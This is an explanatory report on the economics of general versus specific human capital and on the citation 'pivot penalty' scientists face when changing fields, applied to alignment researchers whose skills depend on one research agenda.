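# The economics of specialized skills and research staff's exit options

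## General and specific skills, and what it costs to leave

Labor economists distinguish general skills, which raise a person's output at many employers, from specific skills, which raise it at one employer or in one kind of work but little elsewhere. They call both human capital because people invest in skills and collect the return later, much as a firm does with a machine. The distinction matters most when a job ends or changes, because a person who leaves keeps their general skills but loses most of the value of their specific ones.

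A scientist can spend years mastering the methods of one research program and then come to doubt that the program will work. She might still want it to continue, perhaps partly because her salary and standing rest on skills that nobody would pay for if it stopped. How much this influences her depends on what else she could do and on what a move would cost.

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Its researchers disagree about which approaches will succeed, and they organize much of their effort into research agendas, which are sustained lines of research with their own questions, methods and assumptions about what will work. Interpretability researchers, for example, study which computations inside a trained model produce its behavior. Agent foundations researchers use mathematical and conceptual work, largely independent of present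 models, to study what goals, agency and trust between agents are. The field is varied enough that *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual catalogue, contains about 800 links. An agenda-specific skill is specific human capital whose value depends on one agenda continuing.

Alignment researchers work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They also work at nonprofits such as Redwood Research, in university groups and at government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and some work independently on grants. Headcounts are rough because some names appear at more than one organization and contractors appear at none. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), by a contractor who spent several weeks mapping these organizations, reports both problems. The contractor also found almost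 no safety staff at two large AI developers, DeepSeek and xAI, so a list of AI companies overstates the number of places where an alignment researcher could find similar work.

### Who pays for a skill

The standard theory comes from the economist Gary Becker, who asked in *Investment in Human Capital* (1962) who pays when a worker learns on the job. Training is expensive even without a fee, because the trainee produces less while learning and others spend time teaching.

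When a hospital trains an intern, she gains skills that other hospitals can also use. In a competitive market, they bid for her once she is trained, until her pay equals the value of what she produces. The first hospital has to match that pay to keep her, so it cannot recover the cost of training her. It will therefore train her only if she bears the cost herself by accepting low pay during training. She has good reason to accept, because she receives the whole later gain. Becker's example of an employer that ignored this logic was the American military, which paid for training in piloting and machine repair and then did not match civilian wages. It recruited trainees easily but lost them afterwards. Well over 90 percent of the country's commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces.

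Specific training changes the bargain. It ranges from flying fighter aircraft to the ordinary business of learning how an organization works, and outside firms will pay little or nothing for it. If the employer bore the whole cost and kept the whole return, the worker would earn no more than she could elsewhere. She could quit at no loss to herself, and the employer's investment would go with her. If the worker bore the whole cost, a layoff would wipe out her investment instead. Becker concluded that the two sides share the cost and the return. (A worker may still hold back from learning the skill if she expects the employer to claim more than its share later, a problem economists call hold-up.)

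To illustrate the difference between general and specific skills, suppose there are two periods and no discounting. An untrained worker produces 100 in each period. Training costs 20 in the first period and raises output to 130 in the second.

If the skill is general, the worker pays for the training, so she earns 80 (100 minus 20) in the first period and her full output of 130 in the second. If the skill is specific and the two sides split the later gain of 30 equally, she earns 115 in the second period and the employer keeps 15. Because employers compete for recruits, they offer that 15 at the start, which raises the first-period wage from 80 to 95.

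| | General skill | Specific skill |
|---|---|---|
| First-period wage | 80 | 95 |
| Second-period wage | 130 | 115 |
| Second-period wage elsewhere | 130 | 100 |
| Worker's loss from leaving after training | 0 | 15 |
| Employer's loss if she leaves | 0 | 15 |

Both workers earn 210 in total. The one with specific training has the lower wage in the second period, but only she would lose pay by leaving. Becker warned that readers easily get this backwards. General training raises pay everywhere, so it creates no gap between pay in the present job and pay in the next one.

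The employer also has a reason to keep her. She produces 130 and costs 115, so the value of her work could fall by up to 15 before the employer gained anything by letting her go. For this reason, Becker expected fewer resignations and fewer layoffs among staff with specific training.

That protection has a limit that matters for research organizations. If the employer drops the work that uses the skill but keeps the worker, her output falls back to 100, and she loses 15 unless the employer chooses to keep paying her 115. This report calls such a change "redirection" when an organization moves from one research agenda to another and keeps some or all of its staff. A researcher in her position has a financial reason to oppose redirection as well as dismissal.

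Several organizations may pursue the same research agenda, so skills specific to an agenda need not be specific to one employer. Becker considered skills that belong to a type of work rather than to a firm, such as carpentry or French law. No single firm can readily collect the return on these skills, so trainees tend to pay for them, as they do for general skills. But people who have such skills seldom leave the occupation. In the example, a researcher whose agenda has several competing employers would earn 80 and then 130. She could move among those employers without loss, but would lose 30 by leaving the agenda. If only one organization pursued the agenda, her later wage would be 115 and she would lose half as much by leaving, 15, like the worker whose skill only one firm can use. Competition for an agenda's specialists thus protects them from any one employer's decisions, but increases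 what they lose if the whole field gives the agenda up.

### The stay-or-leave condition

Pay is only part of what a researcher gives up by leaving. A person's outside option is the best position she could get by leaving, counting pay, the interest of the work and its mission. She stays if

w + v ≥ w′ + v′ − m

where w is her pay in the present job and v the value to her, in money terms, of everything else about it. The same letters with a prime stand for the outside option, and m is the cost of moving: searching, retraining, perhaps relocating. Her rent is the amount by which the present position is better than the outside option, or (w + v) − (w′ + v′). Her exit cost is everything she would lose by moving, which is the rent plus m.

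The specifically trained worker illustrates this condition. She earns 115, could earn 100 elsewhere, would like both jobs equally well and would spend 10 on moving, so her rent is 15 and her exit cost is 25. If she loses faith in the agenda and the work becomes worth 20 less to her, her rent falls to −5 and her exit cost to 5. She would take the other job if moving were free, but it costs 10, so she stays. She would still be 5 worse off if her employer cancelled the agenda and she had to leave, so she wants it to continue even though she doubts it.

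Rents are common outside research. Lamadon, Mogstad and Setzler (2022), in *Imperfect Competition, Compensating Differentials and Rent Sharing in the U.S. Labor Market*, used American tax records from 2001 to 2015 to estimate that workers would on average give up 13 percent of their wages to stay in their present jobs. In their model, those rents come from workers' tastes rather than from specific skills. People differ in how much they care about a short commute, a flexible schedule or a certain kind of task, and many have found an employer that suits them. A generalist can therefore have a sizable rent too, so someone's reluctance to leave is weak evidence that her skills are narrow.

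Equally productive people can also face quite different outside options. Caldwell and Danieli (2024), in *Outside Options in the Labour Market*, measured German workers' outside options from their skills, preferences and commuting costs, and attributed 20 percent of the gender earnings gap to differences in those options.

All of this assumes that people know what they could earn elsewhere, and often they do not. *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options*, by Jäger, Roth and colleagues, compares how German employees expected their pay to change if they had to move to their next-best employer with what happened to coworkers who left involuntarily. Workers whose pay would change by 10 percent expected a change of about 1 percent. They took their current wage as a guide to wages elsewhere. In a separate experiment, the researchers told some participants what similar workers earn. A rise of 10 percentage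 points in what people believed they could earn elsewhere increased their stated probability of quitting by 2.6 percentage points, though the experiment recorded only intentions, not whether anyone changed jobs.

This result is usually applied to people in badly paid jobs who do not realize they could do better. If well-paid specialists also assume that other employers pay roughly what they earn now, they underestimate what they would lose by leaving, and will feel less incentive to protect the agenda than they actually have. The survey covered ordinary employees and mainly asked about wages, so we can only guess how far this holds for researchers. They may know the few employers in their field very well and still misjudge what they could earn outside it.

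### When general skills behave like specific ones

Becker's result on general training assumes that trained workers can move freely and that employers bid their pay up to the full value of their output. Employers often behave as though the market were less competitive than that. Acemoglu and Pischke (1999), in *Beyond Becker*, collected cases in which firms pay for skills that workers can use anywhere. German apprentices follow a prescribed curriculum and sit an outside examination, yet in 1991 the largest German firms bore a net cost of around 7,500 marks a year per apprentice, on conservative assumptions. American temporary-help agencies teach typing and computer skills to people who are free to leave afterwards. Loewenstein and Spletzer, in *Dividing the Costs and Returns to General Training*, found in survey data on young Americans that employers often paid for apparently general courses.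 Such training raised wages more when a previous employer had paid for it than when the current one had, which suggests that workers collect the full return only after they move.

Acemoglu and Pischke (1999), in *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training*, traced this to frictions in the labor market. If the worker in the earlier example, who produces 130 after training, has a fully general skill, she would produce 130 at any firm. But if changing jobs costs her 15, her present employer can keep her by paying 115, the same wage as the worker with a specific skill. In their phrase, frictions turn "technologically" general skills into "de facto" specific ones.

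A moving cost does not by itself explain why the employer would pay for training. If an untrained worker also loses 15 by moving, the employer pays her 85 and makes the same 15 on her as on the trained one, so it gains nothing from training. The employer starts to contribute when the cost of leaving rises with skill. If leaving costs the untrained worker 5 and the trained one 15, the employer earns 10 more from the trained worker and will put up to 10 toward her training. Economists call this a compressed wage structure, because pay rises with skill more slowly than output does. Nobody can therefore work out a researcher's exit cost from who paid for her training, since a fixed moving cost makes it just as expensive for her to leave but gives the employer no reason to pay for training.

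One source of friction is search. A worker who quits may not find another job at once, and her next employer will also keep a share of what she produces. Another is that outsiders cannot easily see how much she has learned or how able she is, so they offer her less than she is worth. General and specific skills can also depend on each other. Acemoglu and Pischke give the example of software that is much more useful to an employee who knows exactly what her division is trying to do. Employers may also want the same skills in different proportions, so that a mix that suits one employer suits few others.

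Each of these could apply to alignment research. A researcher who is good at running experiments on large models has a skill that many companies want. But other employers will pay her for only part of it if the evidence of her ability is internal work they have never read, or if she is fast mainly because she knows one lab's tools. Her exit cost can also change while her skills stay the same. It falls when a new employer opens nearby and rises when the only other group in her area closes. Becker noted the extreme case of an isolated company town, where all training is specific, whatever its content, because there are no other jobs.

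### Incentive and judgment

A high exit cost gives a person a reason to favor continuing an agenda, but it does not show that this reason affects her judgment of the agenda. The condition w + v ≥ w′ + v′ − m describes only whether she stays, and she might stay for the pay while telling colleagues that the work is not making progress.

Research on political opinion gives some reason for caution about linking people's views to their personal stakes. Sears, Lau and colleagues (1980), in *Self-Interest vs. Symbolic Politics in Policy Attitudes and Presidential Voting*, studied American voters' views on unemployment, national health insurance, school busing and law and order. Personal stakes had very little effect on what people wanted the government to do, and long-held political attitudes mattered much more. *Self-Interest, Symbolic Attitudes, and Support for Public Policy* (2009) found the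 same in surveys from 1972 to 2004 on guaranteed jobs and incomes and on health insurance. However, researchers writing for ProSocial World argue that self-interest does shape political views, and that studies finding otherwise artificially separate a person's own interests from those of the groups she belongs to.

A voter is a poor stand-in for a researcher. One vote hardly ever decides a policy, and the policy's effect on the voter's own income is often small or hard to work out. A senior researcher on a team of ten may have a real say in whether the team's agenda continues, and she knows that her job depends on it. Self-interest therefore has more opportunity to influence her position than a voter's. The voter studies are a good reason not to assume that self-interest sways researchers, but they cannot rule it out.

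People who think an agenda is promising are more likely to spend years on its methods, so specialists would tend to support it even if exit costs had no influence on their views. Counting how many specialists defend the agenda therefore cannot show whether exit costs affect their opinions. It would be more informative to track whether the same people's opinions change when their exit costs change for a reason unrelated to the merits of the research, such as a new employer starting to hire in their specialty.

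## Measuring how narrow a skill is

Sorting skills into general and specific is too coarse to show whether a researcher's exit cost has changed, because few skills are useful at exactly one employer. Lazear (2003) noted in *Firm-Specific Human Capital* that economists who need an example of a firm-specific skill resort to citing knowledge of where the restrooms are or whom to ask to get something done. Yet in many wage studies, pay rises nearly as much with years at one employer as with years of work in general, and such knowledge can hardly be worth that much.

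Lazear's answer was that each skill may be general even if the combination is not. He described a start-up that sold tax software, whose managers needed some tax law, some economics and some Java programming. Many firms pay for each of these skills, but few need all three in the same proportions. A manager who left would probably end up in a job that used only part of their knowledge.

### The skill-weights model

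Suppose there are two skills, A and B, and each employer puts a weight λ, between 0 and 1, on A and the remaining weight on B. A worker's output at that employer is

y = λA + (1 − λ)B

Two hypothetical researchers each have 10 units of skill, divided between machine-learning engineering and the mathematics of one research agenda. The theorist has 2 units of engineering and 8 of mathematics, and the engineer has 8 of engineering and 2 of mathematics.

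| Employer | Weight on engineering | Theorist's output | Engineer's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute devoted to the agenda | 0.2 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Applied research lab | 0.8 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| Software company | 0.9 | 2.6 | 7.4 |

If the theorist has to leave the institute and finds work only at the applied lab, her output falls from 6.8 to 3.2. If the engineer leaves the applied lab for the software company, his output rises from 6.8 to 7.4. In general, the loss from moving is the difference between the two employers' weights times the difference between the worker's two skills, or (λ₁ − λ₂)(A − B). For the theorist, the loss is −0.6 × −6, or 3.6. For the engineer, it is −0.1 × 6, or −0.6, which is a gain of 0.6. A researcher with 5 units of each skill would produce 5 at any employer, so she could move without loss, but she would never be as productive as either specialist in the right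 job.

The engineer's skills are exactly as lopsided as the theorist's, and he too would produce only 3.2 at the institute. He is safer because more employers want a mix of skills like his.

### How many similar employers there are

Economists call a labor market thick when job seekers get many offers for jobs similar to their last one. In Lazear's model, a worker who loses her job in a thicker market gets two offers instead of one and takes the better fit.

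His idea extends to more offers. Suppose pay equals output, and every offer the theorist gets comes either from an institute like her old one, where she loses nothing, or from an applied lab, where she loses 3.6. If one employer in ten is like her old one, a single offer leaves her with an expected loss of 0.9 × 3.6, or 3.24. Each further offer multiplies the expected loss by 0.9, because she loses 3.6 only if every offer comes from an applied lab.

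| Offers received | Expected loss if 1 employer in 10 is similar | Expected loss if 3 in 10 are similar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.24 | 2.52 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 2.13 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 0.10 |

The calculation treats offers as independent, which is optimistic when only three or four employers hire for an agenda. If funders lose interest in the agenda, those employers may all stop hiring at once, just when the theorist needs a new job.

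This result has no obvious counterpart in the older idea of firm-specific skill. Knowing one firm's office politics is worth nothing at other firms, no matter how many there are.

The number of similar employers also affects pay, as it did in the example of Becker's model. If the theorist and a lone institute split the difference between 6.8 and 3.2, she earns 5.0. If a second institute with the same weights bids for her, she can expect something close to 6.8. (Lazear himself set the bargaining aside and counted only the part of each skill that the worker captures in pay.)

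A worker who expects to lose by changing employers will not pay the full cost of learning an unusual mix of skills, so the employer has to contribute, even though other firms would value each skill on its own. Lazear concluded that the more unusual the mix, the larger the employer's share. This is a second reason, besides the frictions Acemoglu and Pischke described, that firms pay for training that looks general. Competition among similar employers shifts the cost back to the trainee, as it does for Becker's carpenters.

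People also choose how narrow to become. In Lazear's model a worker expects to stay with her employer with probability p, and she keeps learning engineering until the cost of one more unit equals

pλ₁ + (1 − p)λ̄

where λ₁ is her employer's weight on engineering and λ̄ the average weight elsewhere. Suppose λ₁ is 0.2, λ̄ is 0.7, and the cost of another unit of a skill equals the amount of it she already has. If she is 90 percent sure of staying, she acquires 0.25 units of engineering and 0.75 of mathematics, and a move to the average outside employer would cost her 0.25. If she thinks her chances of staying are even, she acquires 0.45 and 0.55, and the same move would cost her only 0.05. Greater job security has made her five times as exposed. Lazear also showed that investment becomes more skewed toward the employer's needs the longer a person stays, since each year she survives makes the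 next one likelier to count.

A worker in a thick market can specialize more than one in a thin market, because she will probably find another employer that wants the same mix of skills, and she still loses less when she moves. A very specialized résumé is therefore weak evidence of a high exit cost.

Lazear simulated workers with a 90 percent chance of staying with their employer to check whether general skills alone could explain the wage patterns. When the weights employers put on two skills varied evenly between 0 and 1, the return to years with an employer was 30 percent of the return to years of work. When each employer used only one of the skills, it was about 90 percent. The simulation shows only that the explanation is possible, and evidence for it has to come from people who changed jobs.

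### The firm or the kind of work

If Lazear is right, changing the kind of work you do should lower your wage more than changing employers. Neal (1995), in *Industry-Specific Human Capital*, tested a version of this with the Displaced Worker Surveys, which cover Americans who lost their jobs through events such as plant closures. These workers had all left their old firms, so firm-specific skill could not explain any wage gain they still got from their years there. Among those who found work in the same industry, years in the old job raised the new wage about as much as years in a current job normally do. Those who changed industry lost wages, and the loss was larger for people with more experience and longer tenure.

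Parent (2000), in *Industry-Specific Capital and the Wage Profile*, reached a similar result with two surveys that followed Americans over time. An earlier analysis of one of them, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, had estimated that ten years with an employer raised pay by about 25 percent. When Parent added each person's total experience in the industry to the equation, that return almost disappeared.

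Kambourov and Manovskii (2009), in *Occupational Specificity of Human Capital*, argued that occupation matters more than industry. Using the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, they found that five years in an occupation was associated with wages 12 to 20 percent higher, other things equal. Once they included occupational experience, time with an employer or in an industry explained little. People whose jobs suit them tend both to stay and to earn more, which would exaggerate the return to staying. Kambourov and Manovskii reduced this bias by using only the difference between a worker's tenure and its average over the same spell of work, which removes the effect of a constantly good fit. Displaced workers lost 18 percent of their pay if they changed occupation and 6 percent if they did not, according to figures reproduced in Kredler's (2007) slides on an earlier draft of the paper.

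Occupation is hard to record accurately. Survey staff assign codes from short job descriptions, so a slightly different description can be recorded as a new occupation. In their preferred estimates, Kambourov and Manovskii therefore counted a change of occupation only when the employer changed too. Sullivan (2008), in *Empirical Evidence on Occupation and Industry Specific Human Capital*, objected that many people do change occupation without changing employer. These people most resemble researchers who are redirected to new work.

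Sullivan used a survey of young Americans that, from 1994, asked respondents directly whether their type of work had changed. Occupation changes within firms then became less common in the data but did not disappear, which suggested that many of the earlier ones had been real. When he ruled such changes out, his estimates for 1,932 white men agreed with Kambourov and Manovskii's. When he allowed them, experience in both the industry and the occupation mattered, and their relative importance varied with the job. Five years of experience in the occupation raised craftsmen's wages by 14 percent, while experience in the industry added nothing. For managers, industry experience mattered instead, and five years of it raised wages by 23 percent. Professionals, the group closest to researchers, gained 22 percent from five years in the occupation and 14 percent from five years in the industry.

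The most direct comparison for graduates comes from Ritter (2016), *Job changes and the return to skills and tenure*, a preliminary analysis of 13,686 college-educated Americans surveyed in 2010 and again in 2013. Respondents reported whether they had changed employer, type of job or both. For men who changed both, leaving a job held for five years reduced the gain from moving by about 12 percent of salary, compared with the same kind of move by people with no tenure. For women the figure was 17 percent. When only the employer changed, the reduction was close to zero for men and 3 percent for women. Ritter read this as support for Lazear. However, the large losses are estimated from only 585 people who changed both, and men who had lost their jobs earned somewhat less because of lost tenure even when they found similar work.

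The employer may still matter. *Returns to Tenure* (Theodoropoulos and Singleton, 2026) compares 47 studies, whose estimates of the wage gain from up to ten years with one employer range from near zero to almost 30 percent. Good matches between workers and employers last longer, which pushes the estimates up. Growing firms tend to raise pay and hire newcomers at the same time, which pushes many of them down. The paper concludes that such estimates should not be read as the value of firm-specific skill.

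### Distance between tasks

Occupation and industry codes record that a worker changed category, but not how much the work changed. A carpenter who becomes a cabinet maker has changed occupation, as has one who becomes a baker, but the cabinet maker can still use most of what he knows. In *Human Capital Specificity*, Poletaev and Robinson (2008) scored American jobs on four basic skills and compared displaced workers' old and new jobs. Large pay losses were more closely associated with a change in the mix of skills than with a change of industry or occupation code. They also repeated Neal's analysis with the skill measures added and found further evidence that the specific element of human capital lay in broad skills.

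Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, turned this into a continuous measure. They called the relevant skill task-specific human capital, meaning skill that keeps its value in other occupations to the extent that those occupations involve similar tasks. German surveys of about 30,000 employees at a time had asked people which of 19 tasks they performed, from repairing and cleaning to teaching and planning. For each of 64 occupations, Gathmann and Schönberg listed the share of workers who performed each task. They treated the list as a direction in space and defined the distance between occupations o and o′ as

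1 − Σ qⱼqⱼ′ / √(Σ qⱼ² × Σ qⱼ′²)

where qⱼ and qⱼ′ are the shares performing task j in each. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The distance is 0 when two occupations combine tasks in the same proportions and 1 when they have no task in common.

The formula can be applied to the hypothetical researchers by using the employers' weights in place of task shares. The theorist's move from the institute (0.2, 0.8) to the applied lab (0.8, 0.2) then has a distance of 0.53, while the engineer's move from the lab to the software company (0.9, 0.1) has a distance of less than 0.01. In the German data, the average distance between occupations was 0.24. Printers and paper-pulp workers were the closest pair, at 0.002, and the longest move was between banking and unskilled construction work.

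Gathmann and Schönberg then followed men in West Germany through social security records from 1975 to 2001. Those who changed occupation moved much shorter distances than if they had chosen at random among the available jobs. Moves also became shorter as careers went on, especially among university graduates. After a short move, pay in the old occupation was a good predictor of pay in the new one, but it predicted almost nothing for graduates who made the longest moves.

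Gathmann and Schönberg (2010) estimated that a graduate who lost his job after ten years in an occupation would lose 12.3 percent of his wage if he found closely related work (the nearest tenth of observed moves) and 30.1 percent if he had to move far (the farthest tenth). They attributed up to 52 percent of overall wage growth to task-specific skill. People who leave an occupation thus keep more than the older theory implied, but how much they keep depends on whether a nearby job is open to them.

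### What a pay loss consists of

When pay falls after a job loss, lost skill is only one possible reason. The worker may have spent years finding a job that suited her, and now has to search again. Lazear's equation describes this case equally well, because output is the same whether she learned her mix of skills on the job or brought it with her. The old employer may also have paid everyone well. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) listed unions, internal promotion systems and efficiency wages (pay set above the market rate to encourage effort) among the explanations economists had offered. *Why Do Earnings Fall with Job Displacement*, a review of these theories, concludes that specific human capital cannot explain the losses by itself.

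Selection complicates the comparison further. Employers may dismiss their weaker staff first, and those people would earn less anywhere. Studies of plant closures largely avoid this problem because everyone loses their job, but selection can still affect which occupations people enter afterward. Someone who moves to a distant occupation may have had no better offer, in which case poor prospects explain part of their loss in pay. They may also have found an unusually good fit there, so that their loss understates what a typical person would lose by the same move.

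Gathmann and Schönberg tried to correct for this by using local job markets. A man whose occupation is large in his area, or whose area has many jobs like his, is less likely to have to move to a very different occupation, and they assumed that the local job market did not affect his pay in any other way. Among men who changed firms, the estimated return to task-specific experience rose after the correction. Among men who had lost jobs in plant closures, the estimates became too imprecise to support much of a conclusion. The link between occupational distance and lost pay therefore seems sound, but its exact size is uncertain.

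The cause of a pay loss hardly changes a researcher's financial stake in her agenda, because she loses the money either way. But it does affect how the loss can be reduced. Retraining can replace a lost skill and help with the job search can restore a good match, though neither will bring back a premium that the old employer paid to everyone.

### Measuring a research group

A research group can measure how far its tasks overlap with those of other employers before anyone leaves. It could list tasks such as writing training code, designing evaluations, proving theorems and managing people, then record what share of its own staff, and of the staff at places that might hire them, performs each. The result can depend on how finely the list divides tasks. A theorist looks close to any university mathematician if proving theorems is a single entry, but far from nearly everyone if the agenda's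 own formalism is listed separately. Gathmann and Schönberg got similar results when they collapsed their 19 tasks into three groups, but occupations such as baking and accounting differ more than two research teams do, so that finding may not carry over. A group would do well to try both a coarse list and a fine one. The formula also gives the same distance in both directions, although learning the mathematics may be much harder for an engineer than learning to code is for a theorist, or the reverse.

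Counting similar employers is simpler, provided the count includes only organizations that have recently hired for a comparable mix of skills, not every organization listed in a directory. Three institutes that depend on the same funder should count as little more than one, since they are likely to stop hiring at the same time.

The change in pay when people move jobs is closer to what they lose, but only people who have left can provide it. A team of ten will have few of them, and most will have left for a good offer. In Ritter's data, people who changed jobs did better on average than those who stayed, but this is weak evidence of what the stayers could have earned. People who leave because of closures or cancelled projects are a fairer sample. Pay is also only one part of the outside option.

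The time people take to find work can reflect a difficulty in changing jobs that their new salary does not show. A long search may mean that suitable jobs are scarce, or that the person has savings and is holding out for a good one, so it helps to look at search time and salary together. Someone who found a job in a month at two-thirds of her old pay may have had worse options than someone who took a year to find one without a pay cut.

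## What scientists lose when they change fields

Many changes of research topic don't show up in pay records, because the scientist often keeps her employer and salary. Her work may still be weaker for a while, or other scientists may notice it less. Publication records capture some of these losses. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses these records to compare how far scientists moved from their earlier work with how often their new work was cited.

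### The pivot penalty

Hill and colleagues measured distance by the journals that a paper cites. They listed the journals in each paper's references, weighted by how often the paper cites each one. The size of a pivot is the distance between the new paper's list and the list for everything its author published in the previous three years. They calculated this distance as one minus the cosine similarity, the same formula used for task distance. If a scientist used to cite journals A and B equally and her new paper cites B and C equally, the pivot is 0.5. If the new paper cites none of her old journals, the pivot is 1. For papers with several authors, they averaged the measure across the team.

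Three authors who wrote about COVID-19 in 2020 illustrate the pivot scale. One had already studied a coronavirus in camels and other viruses in bats, and made a pivot of 0.18. Another had done research on HIV and influenza vaccines, and made a pivot of 0.51. The third had worked on crime statistics before forecasting the epidemic, a pivot of 0.95.

Among 25.8 million papers published from 1970 to 2015, 7.4 percent of those with the smallest pivots were hits, meaning that their citations put them in the top 5 percent for their field and year. The rate was 2.2 percent for papers with the largest pivots. Papers with small pivots were also three to seven times as likely as papers with large ones to pass citation thresholds from the top 10 percent up to the top 0.1 percent. These data do not support the idea that large pivots usually fail but occasionally produce something exceptional.

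Some of the gap arises because people who make large moves differ from those who do not. Among papers from 2010, a pivot of 1 rather than 0 was associated with a hit rate 7.8 percentage points lower. When Hill and colleagues compared each author's papers only with that author's other papers, the difference shrank to 5.3 points.

Few people move that far at once. Papers in a field new to their author have an average pivot of about 0.7, compared with 0.5 for other papers. Hill and colleagues estimate that such a switch lowers the chance of a hit by about 2 percentage points, or 40 percent of the usual chance. Comparing papers by the same author would put the drop closer to 1 point.

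The penalty also appears in American patents, where large pivots were associated with fewer citations and lower market value. Patents may be the better comparison for a research team facing redirection, since companies often decide what their inventors work on.

### Scientists who were pushed or pulled

Scientists may change topic when their old work is going badly, so Hill and colleagues looked for outside events that gave scientists a reason to move. When a journal retracts a paper, scientists who built on it lose part of the basis for their own research, usually through no fault of their own. The researchers followed 164,988 scientists who had cited someone else's paper before it was retracted, and compared them with 162,793 who had similar publication records and had cited other papers from the same journal and year.

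After the retraction, the affected authors' pivots grew by 0.025 relative to the comparison group, and their hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points. Among the 18,505 who had cited the retracted paper more than once, pivots grew by 0.037 and the hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points. Both changes were larger for authors who had relied more on the paper, which suggests that the retraction caused them.

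It is less certain that the move caused the loss. Dividing the 0.4-point loss by the 0.025 pivot implies a loss of 16 points for a pivot from 0 to 1, three times the 5.3 points found by comparing authors with themselves. Perhaps people who are pushed off a topic do worse than people who choose when to leave. But a retraction can also make readers wary of a whole area, which would hurt papers that stay on the old topic, and that damage would be wrongly counted as an effect of the pivot. A smaller test in the same study raises the same doubt. In 2015, a large project failed to replicate 64 psychology findings. The 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited those findings moved by only 0.014, yet their hit rate fell by 1.5 points. Taken literally, this implies an impossible loss of more than 100 percentage points for a full pivot, although the estimate is very imprecise.

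COVID-19 drew scientists to a new topic, and Hill and colleagues found 95,500 papers about it from 2020. These were too recent to have collected many citations, so the study rated each paper by how often its journal had published highly cited papers. The teams were 28 percent larger than usual for their field and included unusually many new coauthors. Papers by larger teams and new collaborators tended to do better, but within each of these groups, and among grant-funded papers, those further from their authors' earlier work still did worse. This pattern appeared in 60 percent of fields for COVID-19 papers, compared with 90 percent for other papers from the same year.

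### What the measure leaves out

A newcomer's lack of standing with a journal's editors and readers probably explains only a minor part of the citation penalty for changing fields. When Hill and colleagues compared only papers that the same person had published in the same journal, the penalty was 26 percent smaller than in a comparison across all of that person's papers. The penalty would be larger if it included papers that never reached a journal, because nearly all preprints with the smallest pivots became published articles within five years, but only two-thirds of those with the largest did.

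The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research, commissioned one evaluation of an earlier draft. Kao and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that the evaluator was concerned that the draft paid too little attention to the benefits of pivoting. The evaluator also thought that the rewards might come later, that journals' preferences might have changed, and that fields might be a better measure than journals. The published paper addresses some of these concerns. The penalty is similar whether one counts citations over two, five or ten years, and it remains when 154 broad fields replace the 40,225 journals.

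Cited journals are a particularly poor guide to a researcher's direction in computer science, where many researchers publish at conferences. The database treats each year's proceedings as a new journal, so a researcher who keeps citing the same conference can appear to have changed direction. Ten of the 153 fields in the study showed no penalty for changing direction, and the three largest of those ten were in computing. The bigger computing fields did show a penalty, but its size for AI researchers is uncertain.

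The concern about benefits is harder to answer with data on single papers, because scientists who change direction hope to gain over many years. *Become a better you* (2021) compared the average topic of physicists' earlier papers with that of their later ones. Physicists who had changed direction more saw a larger rise in the impact of their work and published no less than the others. The comparison leaves out people whose change went so badly that they stopped publishing, so it probably overstates the benefits of changing direction.

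How scientists move between topics also seems to matter. *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023) separated how often scientists change topic from how far they move, and found that those who moved often between closely related topics had the greatest later impact. This could be true alongside the pivot penalty, because a scientist can move far from their original field in steps small enough that no single paper loses much impact.

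Researchers also lose something by staying when the field itself changes. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) studied machine learning after 2013, when deep learning displaced many older methods. Researchers who kept to their earlier directions published more papers, but those papers had less impact, and the gap grew gradually over the decade. A persistent researcher might therefore have seen little warning in the year-to-year figures, and an annual review that counted her papers would have shown her doing well.

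### Career stage

Hill and colleagues found a penalty for changing direction at every career stage. Across all authors, it steepened by 1.6 percent of its starting value with each year of experience, so a scientist 20 years into her career faced a penalty about a third larger than a beginner's.

Comparing authors with themselves gives a different result. For people with equal recent output, an increase in pivot from 0 to 1 was associated with a fall of 5.0 percentage points in the first three years of a career, 3.7 points in years four to nine, and 3.1 points after that. The margins of error are too wide to be sure that the penalty shrinks with experience, but these figures don't support the idea that older scientists are worse at changing topic.

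Other work suggests that early moves can hurt a scientist's career. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2018) found that scientists who switched often in their first 12 years published less and received fewer citations per paper. The measured penalty is smaller for those who change direction when applying to a doctorate. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026), applicants who made a pivot of average size were 0.8 percentage points less likely to be admitted, against a baseline of 15 percent. A recommendation from someone in the new field may have removed about three-quarters of that gap, though the main estimate was not statistically significant.

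*Unraveling topic switching and innovation in science* (Yang, 2025), a study of 1.4 million scientists and 27.6 million papers, linked a rise of one standard deviation in topic switching to a 39 percent higher chance that a paper was disruptive, according to the summary in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026). A paper scores as disruptive when later papers cite it without also citing the work it drew on. This differs from being highly cited, so switching topics could make a paper more disruptive even if the pivot penalty reduces its citations.

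*The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) argues that the index does not capture whether a paper overturned established ideas, and that differences between age groups may only reflect different citation habits. The same objection applies to Yang's result if people who switch topics choose their references differently.

That critique was aimed at Cui and colleagues (2026), whose study bears on the physicist Max Planck's claim that new scientific truths win acceptance because their opponents eventually die, and rarely because those opponents change their minds. Cui and colleagues analyzed more than 12.5 million scientists. Older researchers combined ideas in more unusual ways but were less likely to produce disruptive work, according to Chemistry World's *Scientists produce more novel but less disruptive work as they age*. Even if the index is sound, the finding is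 about what older scientists write, so it doesn't show which ideas they accept.

More direct tests of Planck's claim have given it little support. In *Planck's Principle*, Hull, Tessner and Diamond (1978) found that age explained little of the difference in how quickly British scientists accepted Darwin's theory of evolution. Messeri (1988) found that older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones.

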